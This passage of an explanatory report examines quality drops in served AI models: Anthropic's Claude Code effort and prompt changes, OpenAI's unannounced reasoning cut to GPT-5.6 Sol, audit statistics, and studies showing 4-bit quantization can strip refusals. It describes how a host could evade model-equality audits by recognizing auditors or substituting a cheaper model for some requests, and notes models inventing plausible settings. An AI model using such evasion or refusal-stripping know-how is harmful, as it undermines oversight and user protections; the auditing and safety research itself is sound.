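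These promises fit the faults of August and September 2025 well. Nobody chose the misrouting or the third bug of that summer. That bug, a misconfiguration connected with a speed optimization, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. Anthropic did have to choose between speed and quality when the fast approximate method of choosing words turned out to be faulty. It switched to the exact method and accepted a small loss of efficiency, on the grounds that "Model quality is non-negotiable".

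Six months later, Anthropic made medium effort the default for the sake of speed, knowing from its tests that medium was slightly less intelligent. The April statement is still true if "our models" means the weights, or the models as developers reach them through the API, and Claude Code users who looked for high effort could still find it. But the statement isn't true of what most people received when they opened Claude Code. The promise of 9 September was about model quality and covered "other factors", so it is very hard to reconcile with the March change. Anthropic could reply that speed and usage limits are part of quality too, and that an agent which seems to hang is a bad product. That is a decent defence of the decision, but the reduction was still intentional.

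Many users suspected that the real reason was a shortage of computing power. Anthropic denied this to Axios, but told Fortune that growing demand had "stretched" its infrastructure, particularly at peak hours (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*). It had also introduced usage caps at those hours and was testing a version of its $20 plan without Claude Code on about 2% of new sign-ups. Lower effort helps a company that is short of capacity, whatever its motive. Capacity also affects delay, because a model usually writes more slowly when more users share the same chips. But Anthropic raised the default back to high, and to xhigh for Opus 4.7, while computing power was still short, which it probably would not have done if it had cut effort mainly to save chips. The public evidence shows that Anthropic was short of capacity in March,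 but not that this was why it changed the default.

### Why the tests missed the drops

Anthropic's tests detected the effect of lower reasoning effort, and the company accepted it. The length limits, by contrast, passed weeks of testing, and a small drop in performance is hard to detect.

Suppose that a model solves 80% of the questions in a test, and that a change lowers this to 77%. Both scores contain some luck, so engineers need a rule for deciding when a difference is real. The usual one, the 5% significance level, requires the measured difference to be at least 1.96 standard errors (a standard error is the typical size of the luck). If the test is to pass that bar four times out of five, which statisticians call 80% power, the true difference has to lie another 0.84 standard errors above it. With *n* questions for each version, and *p*₁ and *p*₂ as the true success rates, this means

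$p_1 - p_2 = (1.96 + 0.84)\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$

and solving for *n* gives

$n = \frac{2.80^2 \times (0.80 \times 0.20 + 0.77 \times 0.23)}{0.03^2} \approx 2{,}900$

questions per version. A test with 500 questions per version, which sounds like plenty, would catch the drop only about one time in five.

It helps a lot to give both versions the same questions. The ones that both get right, or both get wrong, then cancel out, and only the disagreements matter. Say that the versions differ on 9% of the questions: the old version alone is right on 6%, and the new version alone on 3%. With *d* for the share of disagreements and *δ* for the drop,

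$n = \frac{2.80^2 \times (d - \delta^2)}{\delta^2} = \frac{7.84 \times (0.09 - 0.0009)}{0.0009} \approx 780$

The assumed 9% disagreement rate may be too low, because the same version can solve a problem on one run and fail it on the next. If the versions disagree on 20% of the questions, the number needed rises to about 1,700. At 34%, the rate expected if the two versions' successes were independent, the advantage disappears and the number returns to 2,900.

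Outside testers have the same problem, with smaller budgets. The monitoring service Marginlab runs 50 programming tasks a day through Claude Code. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, a change in Claude Code's success rate is significant only if it reaches about 13.8 points over one day's 50 tasks, 4.8 points over 350 tasks or 2.3 points over 1,400. The length limits were in place for four days, or about 200 of Marginlab's tasks, so a 3-point drop would have ended long before the tracker could confirm it.

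Testing a 20-line system prompt by removing one line at a time, with 780 questions per test, would take 15,600 runs per model, plus 780 for the full prompt. Even if none of the lines mattered, the 5% rule would be expected to flag one of them by chance. This is a reason for some caution about the 3% drop Anthropic reported, which appeared in one evaluation out of a larger set. Anthropic doesn't say how many questions that evaluation had or whether 3% means percentage points. But two models showed the same drop, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Removing the limits was also easy, so it made sense to act on weak evidence.

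The 2025 routing error would have taken many more questions to detect, because most requests were fine. If misrouted requests succeeded 20 percentage points less often (an invented figure), the overall success rate would have fallen by only 0.16 points in the early weeks, when the error affected 0.8% of traffic. By the first formula, detecting that drop takes nearly a million questions per version. At the 16% peak, it would take about 2,600. Affected users could notice the problem easily because the routing was "sticky": after one message went to the wrong type of server, follow-ups tended to go there too. Other users' sessions were normal, which is why the reports seemed to contradict each other. Testing each group of servers separately is a far more efficient way to catch such an error than testing the average.

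More test questions wouldn't have exposed the caching bug either, unless someone had thought to leave a session idle for an hour. Many Anthropic employees were using a different build of Claude Code from the public one. In 2025, the company's privacy rules had also kept engineers from reading conversations that went wrong unless users reported them.

### Complaints and remedies

Anthropic published its account seven weeks after the first change. LeadDev quotes Rajesh Jethwa, chief technology officer of the consultancy Digiterre, who called the postmortem constructive but late. Nolan reports that some customers had cancelled their subscriptions, and that several felt "gaslit" because Anthropic's early replies had implied that nothing was wrong with the product. The complaints reflected more than rising expectations. Willison (2026), in a note also titled *An update on recent Claude Code quality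 reports*, concluded that they had been "grounded in real problems" and that the fault lay with the scaffolding, not the models.

It is hard to say how much worse Claude Code became. Dave Kennedy, who runs the security firm TrustedSec, said that his team had measured a 47% drop in code quality, based on defects, security problems and completed tasks. Anthropic's 3% figure is much lower, but it covers only the effect of the length limits, while Kennedy's team measured the whole tool in use. The security company Veracode, also cited by Nolan, found vulnerabilities in 52% of the tasks it gave Opus 4.7, against 51% for the much older Opus 4.1, which suggests that Claude's code had long been insecure rather than that it had become worse.

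Anthropic did not address some criticisms. One commenter quoted by InfoQ objected to the company changing the system prompt after publishing benchmark results obtained with an earlier one, and asked that it at least tell users. Others found that Claude Code was handing parts of their work to Haiku, Anthropic's cheapest model, more often than they expected, and that only the detailed logs showed it. A user working interactively would notice poor work from Haiku quickly, but in an automated pipeline it might not surface until several tasks later.

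Anthropic reset all subscribers' usage limits and promised several changes:

- More of its employees would use exactly the build that the public gets.
- Engineers would run a broad set of evaluations, separately for each model, on every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and go on testing the effect of individual lines.
- The automated code reviewer would see more of the surrounding code.
- Any change that might trade away intelligence would go through a broader evaluation, a soak period and a gradual rollout.
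- A new account on X, @ClaudeDevs, would explain product decisions.

During a soak period, a change runs in limited use before it goes any further, so that slow faults have time to appear. This suits faults like the caching bug, which took at least an hour to trigger. In a gradual rollout, a small share of users gets the change first. Engineers can then compare them with everyone else in the same week, so ordinary swings in mood or workload affect both groups equally. With real traffic, 2,900 tasks per group may take only minutes to collect. But real tasks have no answer key, so engineers must rely on indirect signs such as complaints, abandoned sessions or code that users throw away. A gradual rollout catches faults only if the measurements used with it can detect them. Anthropic was already releasing changes to small "canary" groups in 2025 when all three of that summer's bugs got through.

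The remedies Anthropic promised in 2025, which included more sensitive evaluations and continuous testing on the servers customers use, may have worked for the part of the system they covered. In 2026 Anthropic could confirm right away that the API was unaffected. The new problems were in Claude Code, the layer above the API.

The signs since April 2026 have been fairly good, but they are indirect. In August, engineers merged more than 3,000 changes in two weeks to speed up Claude's website and desktop app. Help Net Security's *Claude.ai is about 3x faster after 3,000+ changes* (2026) reports that they put risky changes behind feature flags (switches that turn a change on or off for chosen users), released the riskiest to employees first, and had no rollback or incident that customers noticed. However, noise is easier to avoid when measuring speed than when measuring answer quality. Timings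 varied too much from run to run, so Claude instead counted processor instructions, a measure with no equivalent for answer quality, and an automatic check rejected any change that raised the count.

An outside tracker, AI Stupid Level, had found no sustained decline in Claude Opus 5 by 13 November, after about 50 days of daily tests in coding, reasoning and tool use. It is designed to detect slow declines by adding up small daily deviations until they are too large to be chance. But the tracker is built to catch changes behind a model's API name, and the spring problem did not affect the API. In August, *Anthropic Quietly Moving the Goalposts Again* (claudenews, 2026) repeated a claim from X that "high" effort had started to behave like the old "low" in some sessions, with no mention in the release notes. The claim rests on a single user's post, and nobody seems to have confirmed it.

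Medium effort is now the default again on Anthropic's newer models. Claude Opus 5 ran at high by default, while its successor, Opus 5.5, starts at medium in Claude Code and, according to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, through the API. This time Anthropic has published a reason that users can check. *Model configuration*, in the Claude Code documentation, reports that in Anthropic's tests Opus 5.5 at medium matches or beats Opus 5 at high on coding and office tasks. The effort scale is set separately for each model, and Opus 5.5 tends to think more than Opus 5 at the same level. If the tests are right, someone who upgrades and keeps the default loses no quality, unlike in March, when Anthropic lowered the effort without changing the model. However, a higher level that users saved in the older format of their personal settings doesn't carry over to Opus 5.5, which runs at medium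 until they choose again.

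## GPT-5.6 Sol: a reasoning cut found by users, and how outsiders test served models

OpenAI put GPT-5.6 Sol on general sale on 9 July 2026. Within days, some users of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, reported that Sol was reasoning less than it had at launch. They pointed to "juice", an unpublished number that OpenAI uses internally to set how much a model reasons. Anthropic had announced its lower default for Claude Code, but OpenAI explained the change to Sol only after users noticed it.

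### A few days in July

*GPT-5.6 Sol*, OpenAI's developer page for the model, lists six levels of reasoning effort from "none" to "max", with medium as the default. When OpenAI previewed the model, it described max as giving Sol "the most time to reason deeply". But the company doesn't publish how much reasoning each level provides, so it can reduce the amount without renaming the level.

The reports came during a dispute about usage limits. Subscribers complained that Sol at its highest setting used up their allowance much faster than GPT-5.5 had, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits it "didn't get everything quite right" with ChatGPT Work launch*. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads engineering for Codex, conceded that the most expensive settings had been too easy to select. In a 12 July post quoted by Willison (2026), Sottiaux promised changes that would make Sol "more efficient across the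 board" and use less of people's allowance. Subscribers could not tell from this whether the savings would come from faster GPU code or shorter reasoning.

Latent Space's *Codex usage up >10x in 6 months to 7M users* (2026) summarizes the details Sottiaux posted a day later. Faster serving gave subscribers about 10% more usage, and OpenAI was working to stop Sol from starting too many helper agents at the high and xhigh settings. OpenAI had cut the context limit in Codex from 372,000 to 272,000 tokens. It was also reverting some experimental changes to reasoning effort, the "juice" users had been posting about. OpenAI staff reportedly called these changes a temporary optimization experiment.

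OpenAI experimented with Sol's reasoning in Codex and ChatGPT Work, its agent for office tasks, and said by 13 July that it was undoing the changes. If the experiment began after Sol went on general sale, it lasted about four days. The evidence that it lowered reasoning effort comes from users' reports. OpenAI has not said how much the effort changed, at which levels, for what share of users, or whether the answers got worse. Its long engineering post of 29 July on Sol's efficiency does not mention the experiment.

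The motive is also unclear. In that post OpenAI described a "compute-constrained world" in which demand for models was growing faster than capacity. AINews (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said use of Codex and ChatGPT Work had grown 2.5-fold in a week and warned of scaling hiccups. Less reasoning per request would have saved computing capacity, but it would also have addressed complaints about usage limits. That week OpenAI temporarily lifted its five-hour usage limit for paying subscribers and repeatedly reset their weekly quotas. This makes it unlikely that OpenAI was trying only to reduce its load, though allowing more usage also gave it good reason to use less compute per request.

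The smaller context limit stayed in place after the reasoning experiment ended. Sottiaux had said that subscribers were charged more than intended under the larger limit and that it would return within days, but users were still asking for it in August.

### Asking the model for its settings

Users generally get a juice value by asking the model, because OpenAI appears to write the number into hidden instructions before the conversation. The answer is weak evidence, since a model with no such number in its instructions will often make up a plausible one, and people have posted enough juice values online for a model to have learned which values are plausible.

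Even a correctly copied number can mislead. The number in the instructions stays the same if an operator limits reasoning elsewhere in its software or replaces the weights. A lower number might just reflect a new scale, since developers can reset the scale for each model, as Anthropic does. People who get a surprising number are also more likely to post it. And if an operator tries a change on only some of its users, two people can correctly report different values.

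The reports are more convincing when many people ask in fresh conversations, word the question differently and still get the same number, but the model could be repeating the same wrong answer. OpenAI's acknowledgement in July came closest to settling the matter. Users had much firmer evidence for the smaller context limit, because Codex logs the usable limit in its session records, and that figure fell from 353,400 tokens to 258,400.

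OpenAI can trace a problem much further than outsiders, who have only the model's answers to work from. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, OpenAI's account of an earlier investigation into complaints about Codex, describes a feedback command that let engineers trace a bad conversation to the exact hardware that had processed it. The engineers also removed more than 60 feature flags to narrow the search.

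### Comparing two sets of answers

One bad answer proves very little, because a model picks its words partly at random. But if an operator changes the model, some answers become more common and others rarer, and a statistical test can detect this by comparing two large sets of answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, designed such a test for customers who buy access to an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, from a hosting company. It works like this:

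1. The auditor chooses some prompts. The main experiments used 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles in five languages, which the model had to continue.
2. The auditor collects about ten answers per prompt from a trusted copy of the model and about ten from the host, with the same randomness setting.
3. A program takes the answers to each prompt two at a time and counts the positions at which both have the same token, or the same character if the host returns only text.
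4. It averages these counts for pairs of trusted answers, pairs of host answers and mixed pairs, and computes

$D = \bar{k}_{\text{trusted}} + \bar{k}_{\text{host}} - 2\bar{k}_{\text{mixed}}$

5. It then shuffles the answers between the two sets many times and recalculates *D* each time. If the real *D* is larger than 95% of the shuffled values, the auditor concludes that the host is serving something different.

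Suppose trusted answers agree with one another at 12 of 50 positions on average, the host's answers agree with one another at 14, and mixed pairs agree at 11. Then *D* is 12 + 14 − 2 × 11 = 4. If both sides ran the same model, the three averages would be about equal and *D* would be close to zero.

The test detected quantized and watermarked models 77.4% of the time in the median case, using 250 answers from each side. A watermark is a hidden pattern in word choice that lets a company recognize its own text. The test was much worse at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones, but hosts commonly use 16 bits and few customers would object. It also detected brief extra training on 1,000 examples more than half the time, even when those examples were code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

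Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services, run by nine companies, that offered four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. A service failed only if its outputs differed from those of both the 16-bit and the 32-bit versions of the weights. Eleven failed, including all four of Perplexity's and three of Amazon's four. The auditors used a 1% significance level and repeated each test on ten samples, so chance is unlikely to explain that many failures. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed optimizations that could alter the answers.

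One of the two was Together AI, which had disclosed that it used quantization and still passed every test. Either the services the auditors tested did not use it, or the tests did not detect it. Percy Liang, one of the paper's three authors, co-founded Together. The paper discloses this and states that Together did not see the results before publication.

A failed test shows that the answers differ, not necessarily that they are worse. On a set of programming problems, differences in *D* accounted for only about 39% of the variation in the accuracy gap between two services. Perplexity's version of the smallest Llama 3 model was about as far from Meta's weights as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was, but its sample answers look more repetitive than bad. When asked to continue a text about a book of interviews, the original weights gave varied publication details, while three answers from Perplexity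 all gave the same publisher, city and year. A customer who wanted varied answers would mind this more than one who wanted a single correct answer.

### A cheaper model for some of the requests

Swapping the whole model is usually easy to detect. In simulations by Gao and colleagues, the test caught every swap between unrelated models and about three quarters of the swaps between close relatives, such as the versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. A dishonest host has two ways to make detection harder.

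One is partial substitution. The expected value of *D* then shrinks with the square of *ρ*, the fraction of requests that the cheaper model answers:

$D_{\rho} = \rho^2 D_{1}$

If the host substitutes a tenth of the answers, the signal is a hundredth as large. The random noise in *D* is roughly inversely proportional to the number of answers, so the auditor needs about 100 times as many answers, or 25,000 instead of 250. At the prices Gao and colleagues paid, that would still cost less than $100, but few customers are likely to do it every week.

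The host can also try to recognize the auditor and give that account the genuine model. Sending the same 25 prompts ten times each is fairly conspicuous. *DiFR* (2025) describes a rank-based test by Zhu and colleagues that queries the host only once per prompt. The auditor generates about 100 answers to the same prompt with a trusted copy of the model, then uses that copy's probabilities to rank the host's answer among them. If the host runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. If its answers keep landing near one end over many prompts, the host is running something else. The auditor needs the trusted model's internal probabilities, and therefore its weights and the hardware to run them.

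Both tests compare overall patterns of answers. *DiFR* instead proposes fixing the sampling seed, the starting number that determines a model's random choices. A trusted copy with the same seed should then choose nearly the same tokens, so an auditor can check an answer token by token. Both this method and a cryptographic proof that the host ran the right model require the host to cooperate. Such proofs can also be slow; Gao and colleagues cite a system that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a small image model.

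### Moonshot AI's check on its hosts

Developers of open-weight models have their own reason to test hosts, since customers may blame the model for a host's mistakes. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, published its K2 Vendor Verifier in 2025. It mainly tests tool calls, the structured commands an agent uses to search a database or run a program. A small error in a tool call can stop an agent completely, even if the host's ordinary chat answers look fine.

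The verifier sends the same requests to Moonshot's own service and to the other hosts. It checks whether the model calls a tool on the same requests, and whether each call follows the required format. To measure agreement it uses the F1 score, which penalizes both missing calls and unnecessary ones. Suppose Moonshot's service calls a tool on 500 requests and a host does so on 450, with 400 in common. The score is

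$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 400}{450 + 500} \approx 84\%$

Even two runs of Moonshot's own service would not agree perfectly, because answers vary randomly, so a sensible pass mark has to be below 100%.

This test is more practical than asking whether two sets of text differ, because a host can find and fix badly formed tool calls. It is also narrower, so a host could pass with a compressed model that calls tools correctly but refuses fewer harmful requests. A host that knows the test requests can also tune its system to them. Moonshot sells access to Kimi too, so it is grading its competitors against its own service, and the comparison will not reveal a decline that affects both.

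Sol has no equivalent check. OpenAI keeps the weights private and could run one itself, but it also made the change that users were complaining about.

### When only the effort changes

A provider can change a model's reasoning effort or scaffolding without changing its weights, and even a perfect check of the weights would not detect this. For example, OpenAI roughly tripled Sol's ARC-AGI-3 score with two changes to the test software, while the weights stayed the same.

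Without the weights, nobody outside OpenAI can run the rank-based test on Sol. The two-sample test can still work if the auditor uses answers saved from an earlier date in place of the trusted copy. In July, someone would have had to save a few hundred answers at a known effort level within days of the launch. The choice of prompts would also have mattered, because Sol needs little reasoning to continue a paragraph from Wikipedia, and its answers might look the same after a large cut. A difference between the old and new answers would not have identified the cause. OpenAI warns in the model's system card (the safety report that accompanies a release) that it is "continually iterating" on its models, so the weights may have changed as well.

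The number of reasoning tokens, which OpenAI reports to API customers because they pay for them, is a much better signal. An auditor can send a few hard prompts at a fixed effort level every day and record the counts. To detect a change by a factor *r* with the same reliability as in the Claude Code calculations, the number of answers needed before and after is

$n = \frac{2 \times 2.80^2 \times \sigma^2}{(\ln r)^2}$

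where *σ* is the spread of the logarithm of the token count when the model answers the same prompt repeatedly. If *σ* is 0.5 (an invented but reasonable figure) and the operator cuts reasoning by a quarter, *r* is 0.75 and *n* is about 47, compared with 2,900 for the 3-point drop in success.

But a lower count shows only that the model is reasoning less. OpenAI says it trained GPT-5.6 to take a more direct path through a task, and an updated model might reach equally good answers in fewer tokens. The operator also reports the counts itself, though understating them would reduce what it can bill. An auditor could reasonably check the token counts every day and run a large test of quality only when they change. The system card would help interpret a drop, because it plots Sol's performance against effort instead of giving one score. If customers knew how far OpenAI had moved the product along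 those curves, they could see how much performance it had lost.

### People who become harder to please

Complaints can also increase while a model stays the same. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) looked for this in 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors write a prompt and receive answers from two anonymous models. Visitors can choose a winner, declare a tie or vote that "both are bad", and they learn the models' names only after voting. All the votes were on pairs of models with fixed versions.

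When the same two models were compared, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month; the average share was 17.1%. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that had enough votes in both years to compare directly, and from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. Across all votes, visitors rejected both answers about as often at the end as at the beginning, even though the models on the site had improved so much that one from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against one from May 2023.

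The rise was not mainly due to visitors asking harder questions. It barely changed, at 1.63 points a month, when Chen and colleagues controlled for the language, subject and difficulty of the prompts, and it was 1.30 points on easy English prompts. Fussier people joining the site can't fully explain it either, because returning voters became harsher by 1.90 points a month. Newcomers who arrived later were also harsher from their first vote, presumably because they had already used better models elsewhere. In 2024, when visitors chose a winner, they picked the stronger model as often as before, so they could still tell which answer was better, but they more often thought neither was good enough.

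The records contain no prompt text, so the study can't fully rule out that the questions got harder. The closest substitute for a fixed set of prompts is a group that recurred often on the site. For those prompts, the estimated rise was 1.61 points a month with a standard error of 0.96, which is too uncertain to rule out no change. The study identifies voters by network address, which several people may share. The votes also can't show whether people demanded more of an answer or just got better at finding its flaws.

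Even taken at face value, the trend is far too slow to explain a sudden wave of complaints. At 1.71 points a month, rejections would rise by about 0.2 points in the four days after Sol's release, and by about 2.4 points during the six weeks of trouble with Claude Code. The votes end before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, so they include no changes in reasoning effort. Arena's visitors voted without knowing which models they were judging, whereas Codex users knew they were using Sol and could read other people's complaints about juice. Codex users' opinions could therefore have shifted much faster than the votes did, but the study didn't measure this.

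It is more useful for judging slow declines. Of 18 fixed models with enough votes, 17 appeared to be getting significantly worse, by an average of 1.40 points a month across the group. When Chen and colleagues subtracted the monthly change in votes on other models, the average fell to 0.19. Outsiders could apply the same idea to Sol by asking people to compare its current answers with those of an unaltered open-weight model. If people's standards have risen, they will reject both answers more often, but if Sol has become worse, it will also lose more of the comparisons.

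## Compressed open-weight models: quality kept, refusals lost

Many people who run an open-weight model compress it first. Going from 16 bits per weight to 4 shrinks a 70-billion-weight model from 140 gigabytes to 35. Chat models on phones and laptops are usually 4-bit copies, which a third party often makes with a single command (Kaya, 2026, *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*). People usually check only that the copy is still capable, and assume it still refuses what the original refused.

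### How the rounding works

Quantization stores each weight as a small whole number, along with a scale that a group of weights shares. In the simplest version, a weight *w* with scale *s* becomes

$\hat{w} = s \times \text{round}(w / s)$

For example, in a group with a scale of 0.13, the weights 0.91, −0.34 and 0.07 round to 7, −3 and 1 times the scale, which gives 0.91, −0.39 and 0.13. The first weight is unchanged, the second is slightly off, and the third has nearly doubled.

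Four bits can represent only sixteen values, such as the whole numbers from −8 to 7, so the scale has to be large enough to fit the group's biggest weight. If the first weight were 9.1 instead of 0.91, the scale would have to be 1.3, and the other two weights would both round to zero. Jokar says the ratio of extreme to typical values is what makes 4-bit quantization difficult when 8-bit is comfortable. Smaller groups limit the damage, but each group's scale also takes up space. The 4-bit formats Kaya tested actually use 4.25 to 5 bits per weight, or 37 to 44 gigabytes for a 70-billion-weight model.

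Three kinds of compressed model are common:

- **GPTQ** rounds the weights in steps, and after each step adjusts the weights it has not yet rounded to compensate for the error. It uses sample text to work out which errors matter.
- **AWQ** uses sample text to find the weights that have the most influence on the model's output. It rescales them before rounding so that they lose less precision.
- **GGUF** is a file format for llama.cpp, a program that runs models on ordinary computers. It comes in a range of sizes, from Q8_0 at about 8 bits to Q2_K at between 2 and 3, and many of them keep some parts of the model at higher precision than the rest.

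All three try to keep the compressed model close to the original on ordinary text. Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* that this aim does not protect refusals, which a developer adds in a separate round of training.

### Fifty-one versions of six models

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) is the most direct test of whether refusals survive compression. It covers 51 combinations of model and format, including six uncompressed or least-compressed versions as baselines. The six models come from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi families and have between 1 billion and about 7 billion weights.

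Each version answered 735 quality prompts, which included summarization, question-answering and programming tasks. Kadadekar scored the answers for coherence and for similarity to reference texts in wording (ROUGE-L) and meaning (BERTScore). Another 468 safety prompts tested whether the model refused harmful requests, resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals), answered truthfully and avoided social bias.

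Kadadekar calls a version a hidden danger if its quality is no more than 2 points below the baseline but its refusals have fallen by at least 10 points. A team that checked only quality would approve it. Nine versions met this definition, including seven of the eleven AWQ and GPTQ versions, where refusals fell by 12 to 68 points.

| Format | Versions tested | Hidden dangers | Largest change in refusals, as labelled by a judge model (points) |
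|---|---|---|---|
| GGUF Q8_0 | 4 | 0 | 2.6 |
| GGUF Q6_K | 6 | 0 | 1.8 |
| GGUF Q5_K_M | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
| GGUF Q4_K_M | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
| GGUF Q3_K_S | 6 | 1 | 8.2 |
| GGUF Q2_K | 6 | 1 | 16.4 |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 5 | 3 | 56.8 |
| GPTQ, 4 bits | 6 | 4 | 51.4 |

The worst case was the GPTQ version of Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters. Its BERTScore rose by 8.49 points while its refusal rate fell by 68.18 percentage points. The percentages fit a total of 220 requests, which would mean 150 fewer refusals. Among the remaining refusals, the share that began with the most common opening phrase fell by 33.5 percentage points, and the average length rose by 68 tokens. Kadadekar built a screening index from such changes. It flagged all nine hidden dangers and one near miss, and rated 23 of the 45 compressed versions as low risk. Kadadekar set the index's weights and cut-offs using these same versions,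 so it may work less well on others.

The AWQ and GPTQ versions of the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model lost both quality and refusals, so an ordinary quality check would have caught these failures.

### Why a pooled correlation misleads

A correlation between quality and refusals across many compressed models doesn't justify using quality as a stand-in for safety, because it can mostly reflect differences between the models rather than the effects of compression. Suppose that at three levels of compression, model A scores 80, 78 and 76 for quality and refuses 90%, 92% and 94% of harmful requests. Model B scores 60, 58 and 56, and refuses 50%, 46% and 42%. The correlation across all six points is 0.99, even though model A's refusals rise as its quality falls. The correlation is high mostly because A is better than B at both, an example of Simpson's paradox.

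Kadadekar examined 36 pairings of a quality measure with a safety measure, and in every one the correlation was positive for some of the six models and negative for others. Nearly every pairing would split this way even if quality and safety were unrelated, because all six models would then show the same sign only 2 times in 64. The result shows that quality is no use for predicting safety here, but not that the relationship truly runs in opposite directions in different models. Kadadekar also treats the hidden dangers as stronger evidence than these correlations.

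### The same models with their refusals intact

In *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) also compressed the 1-billion-weight Llama 3.2 to 4 bits, using a different method called NF4. Its refusal rate on 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a collection Kadadekar also drew on, fell by 0.4 points. In Kadadekar's tests, no model's refusal rate changed by more than 2.7 points in the GGUF format closest to 4 bits. Four-bit storage alone therefore can't explain a loss of 60 points or more.

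Refusals may have fallen because of how AWQ and GPTQ round, or because of the software. Kadadekar ran the GGUF versions in one program and the AWQ and GPTQ versions in two others, and the baselines seem to belong to the GGUF series. If the programs wrapped the requests in different instructions or formatting, refusals could have fallen without any rounding at all. The AWQ and GPTQ versions of this Llama both gained about 8 points in BERTScore and lost more than 60 points of refusals, which is suspicious because the two methods make different rounding errors. Running the uncompressed model in the same software would show whether the software caused the drop.

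Kaya's and Kadadekar's results also conflict on the 3-billion-weight Llama 3.2. Kadadekar found that its refusal rate fell 21 to 23 points under AWQ and GPTQ. On Kaya's 400 jailbreak prompts, the standard 4-bit version complied 10.3 points less often than the original, the GPTQ version 5.2 points less often, and the AWQ version about as often. The two studies used different prompts and different compression software, so they could both be right. The standard 4-bit version also refused 5.7 points more of the harmless requests phrased like jailbreaks, so it had not become better at judging harm.

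Kaya then tested whether refusals depend on the size of the rounding error or on its particular pattern. If *W* stands for the original weights and *E* for the error that rounding adds, the compressed model is *W* + *E*. Kaya built a series of models

$W + aE$

with different values of *a*, and others in which *E* was shuffled or replaced with random noise of the same size. The shuffled and random errors changed the Llama's compliance by only −1.1 points on average, compared with −10.3 for the real error. Half the real error (*a* = ½) gave −5.8 points, and its mirror image (*a* = −1) gave +3.7, though that last figure could be chance. So the pattern determined the direction of the change. Every method of rounding has its own pattern, which may be why two 4-bit copies of one model can behave so differently.

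The half-size error hardly affected how well the model predicted ordinary text. A developer who relied on that common check would probably have missed the change in compliance, which was already almost 6 points.

### Uneven losses, and shorter reasoning

Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026) report in *Jagged Robustness* that compression also affects some kinds of safety more than others. They gave Qwen3-4B 300 prompts per test. Compressing the model to 4 bits raised the share of deceptive requests it went along with from 42.7% to 53.7%, and the share of harmful requests it fulfilled from 14.7% to 19%. The measured loss of quality depended on the test. The model's score for following clear instructions fell by only one point, but its success on ordinary users' requests fell by more than eight.

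With 300 prompts, the rise in deception is about 2.7 standard errors, which is unlikely to be chance. The rise in harmful answers is only 1.4 standard errors and could easily be chance. Under AWQ, harmful answers fell by 3.7 points, the opposite direction from most of Kadadekar's AWQ results. A smaller model, with 1.7 billion weights, appeared to fulfill 78% of harmful requests at 4 bits, up from 57%, but 42% of its answers had become repetitive nonsense, so at least part of that rise came from the model breaking down rather than becoming more dangerous.

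In reasoning models, the safety losses from compressing the weights and shortening the reasoning can add up. *Evaluating the Safety and Skill Reasoning of Large Reasoning Models* (Balaji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested models with 1.5 billion and 8 billion weights on 60 jailbreak prompts, at several lengths of reasoning. Longer reasoning made the answers safer at every precision. Storing the weights at 8 bits lowered safety by 3–7%. At 4 bits and 512 tokens of reasoning, the share of safe answers dropped from 40% to 10%.

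With 60 prompts, a difference of 3 to 7 points is only two to four answers, so the 8-bit result is weak evidence of any loss. The 4-bit drop is about 18 answers, which is much stronger evidence. Balaji and colleagues also note that an 8-bit model generates text faster, which leaves time for more reasoning. Their small 8-bit model came within 1.4% of the original's safety by reasoning for twice as many tokens, but took about 19 seconds instead of 15.

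Several other studies found little or no loss:

- *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights gave 2.6 points fewer safe answers in English under AWQ and 4.6 points fewer under GPTQ. Gemma 7B changed by less than a point.
- In *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (2025), people rated the answers themselves, and one 4-bit method lowered a Llama model's safety by less than 0.5%.

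The studies' results are most consistent at 8 bits, where Kaya found no significant change in any of three models and Kadadekar found none above 2.7 points. At 4 bits, the result depends on the model, the method and the test. The studies don't support skipping a safety test when quality has held up. In *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B kept its accuracy on medical questions better than the other models, yet at 4 bits its refusal rate for unsafe medical requests fell from 37.3% to 30.7%. The AWQ and GPTQ versions of that model appear to be the only two of Kadadekar's eleven that passed both the quality and the safety checks.

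### Who judges the refusals

Reading tens of thousands of answers by hand is slow, so researchers use lists of phrases or other language models to decide what counts as a refusal. Both make mistakes, and a mistake that becomes more common after compression looks like an effect of compression. Abbas and colleagues began with a typical phrase list, which found only a third of the refusals in a sample that two people had labelled. (The sample deliberately included known problem cases. One model wrote its refusals with a curly apostrophe, which the list didn't recognize.)

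Measured with the corrected phrase list, refusals across eight small models fell by 4.7 points at 4 bits. After adjusting for the human labels, Abbas and colleagues estimated a smaller fall of 3.6 points and a 2.6-point rise in harmful answers.

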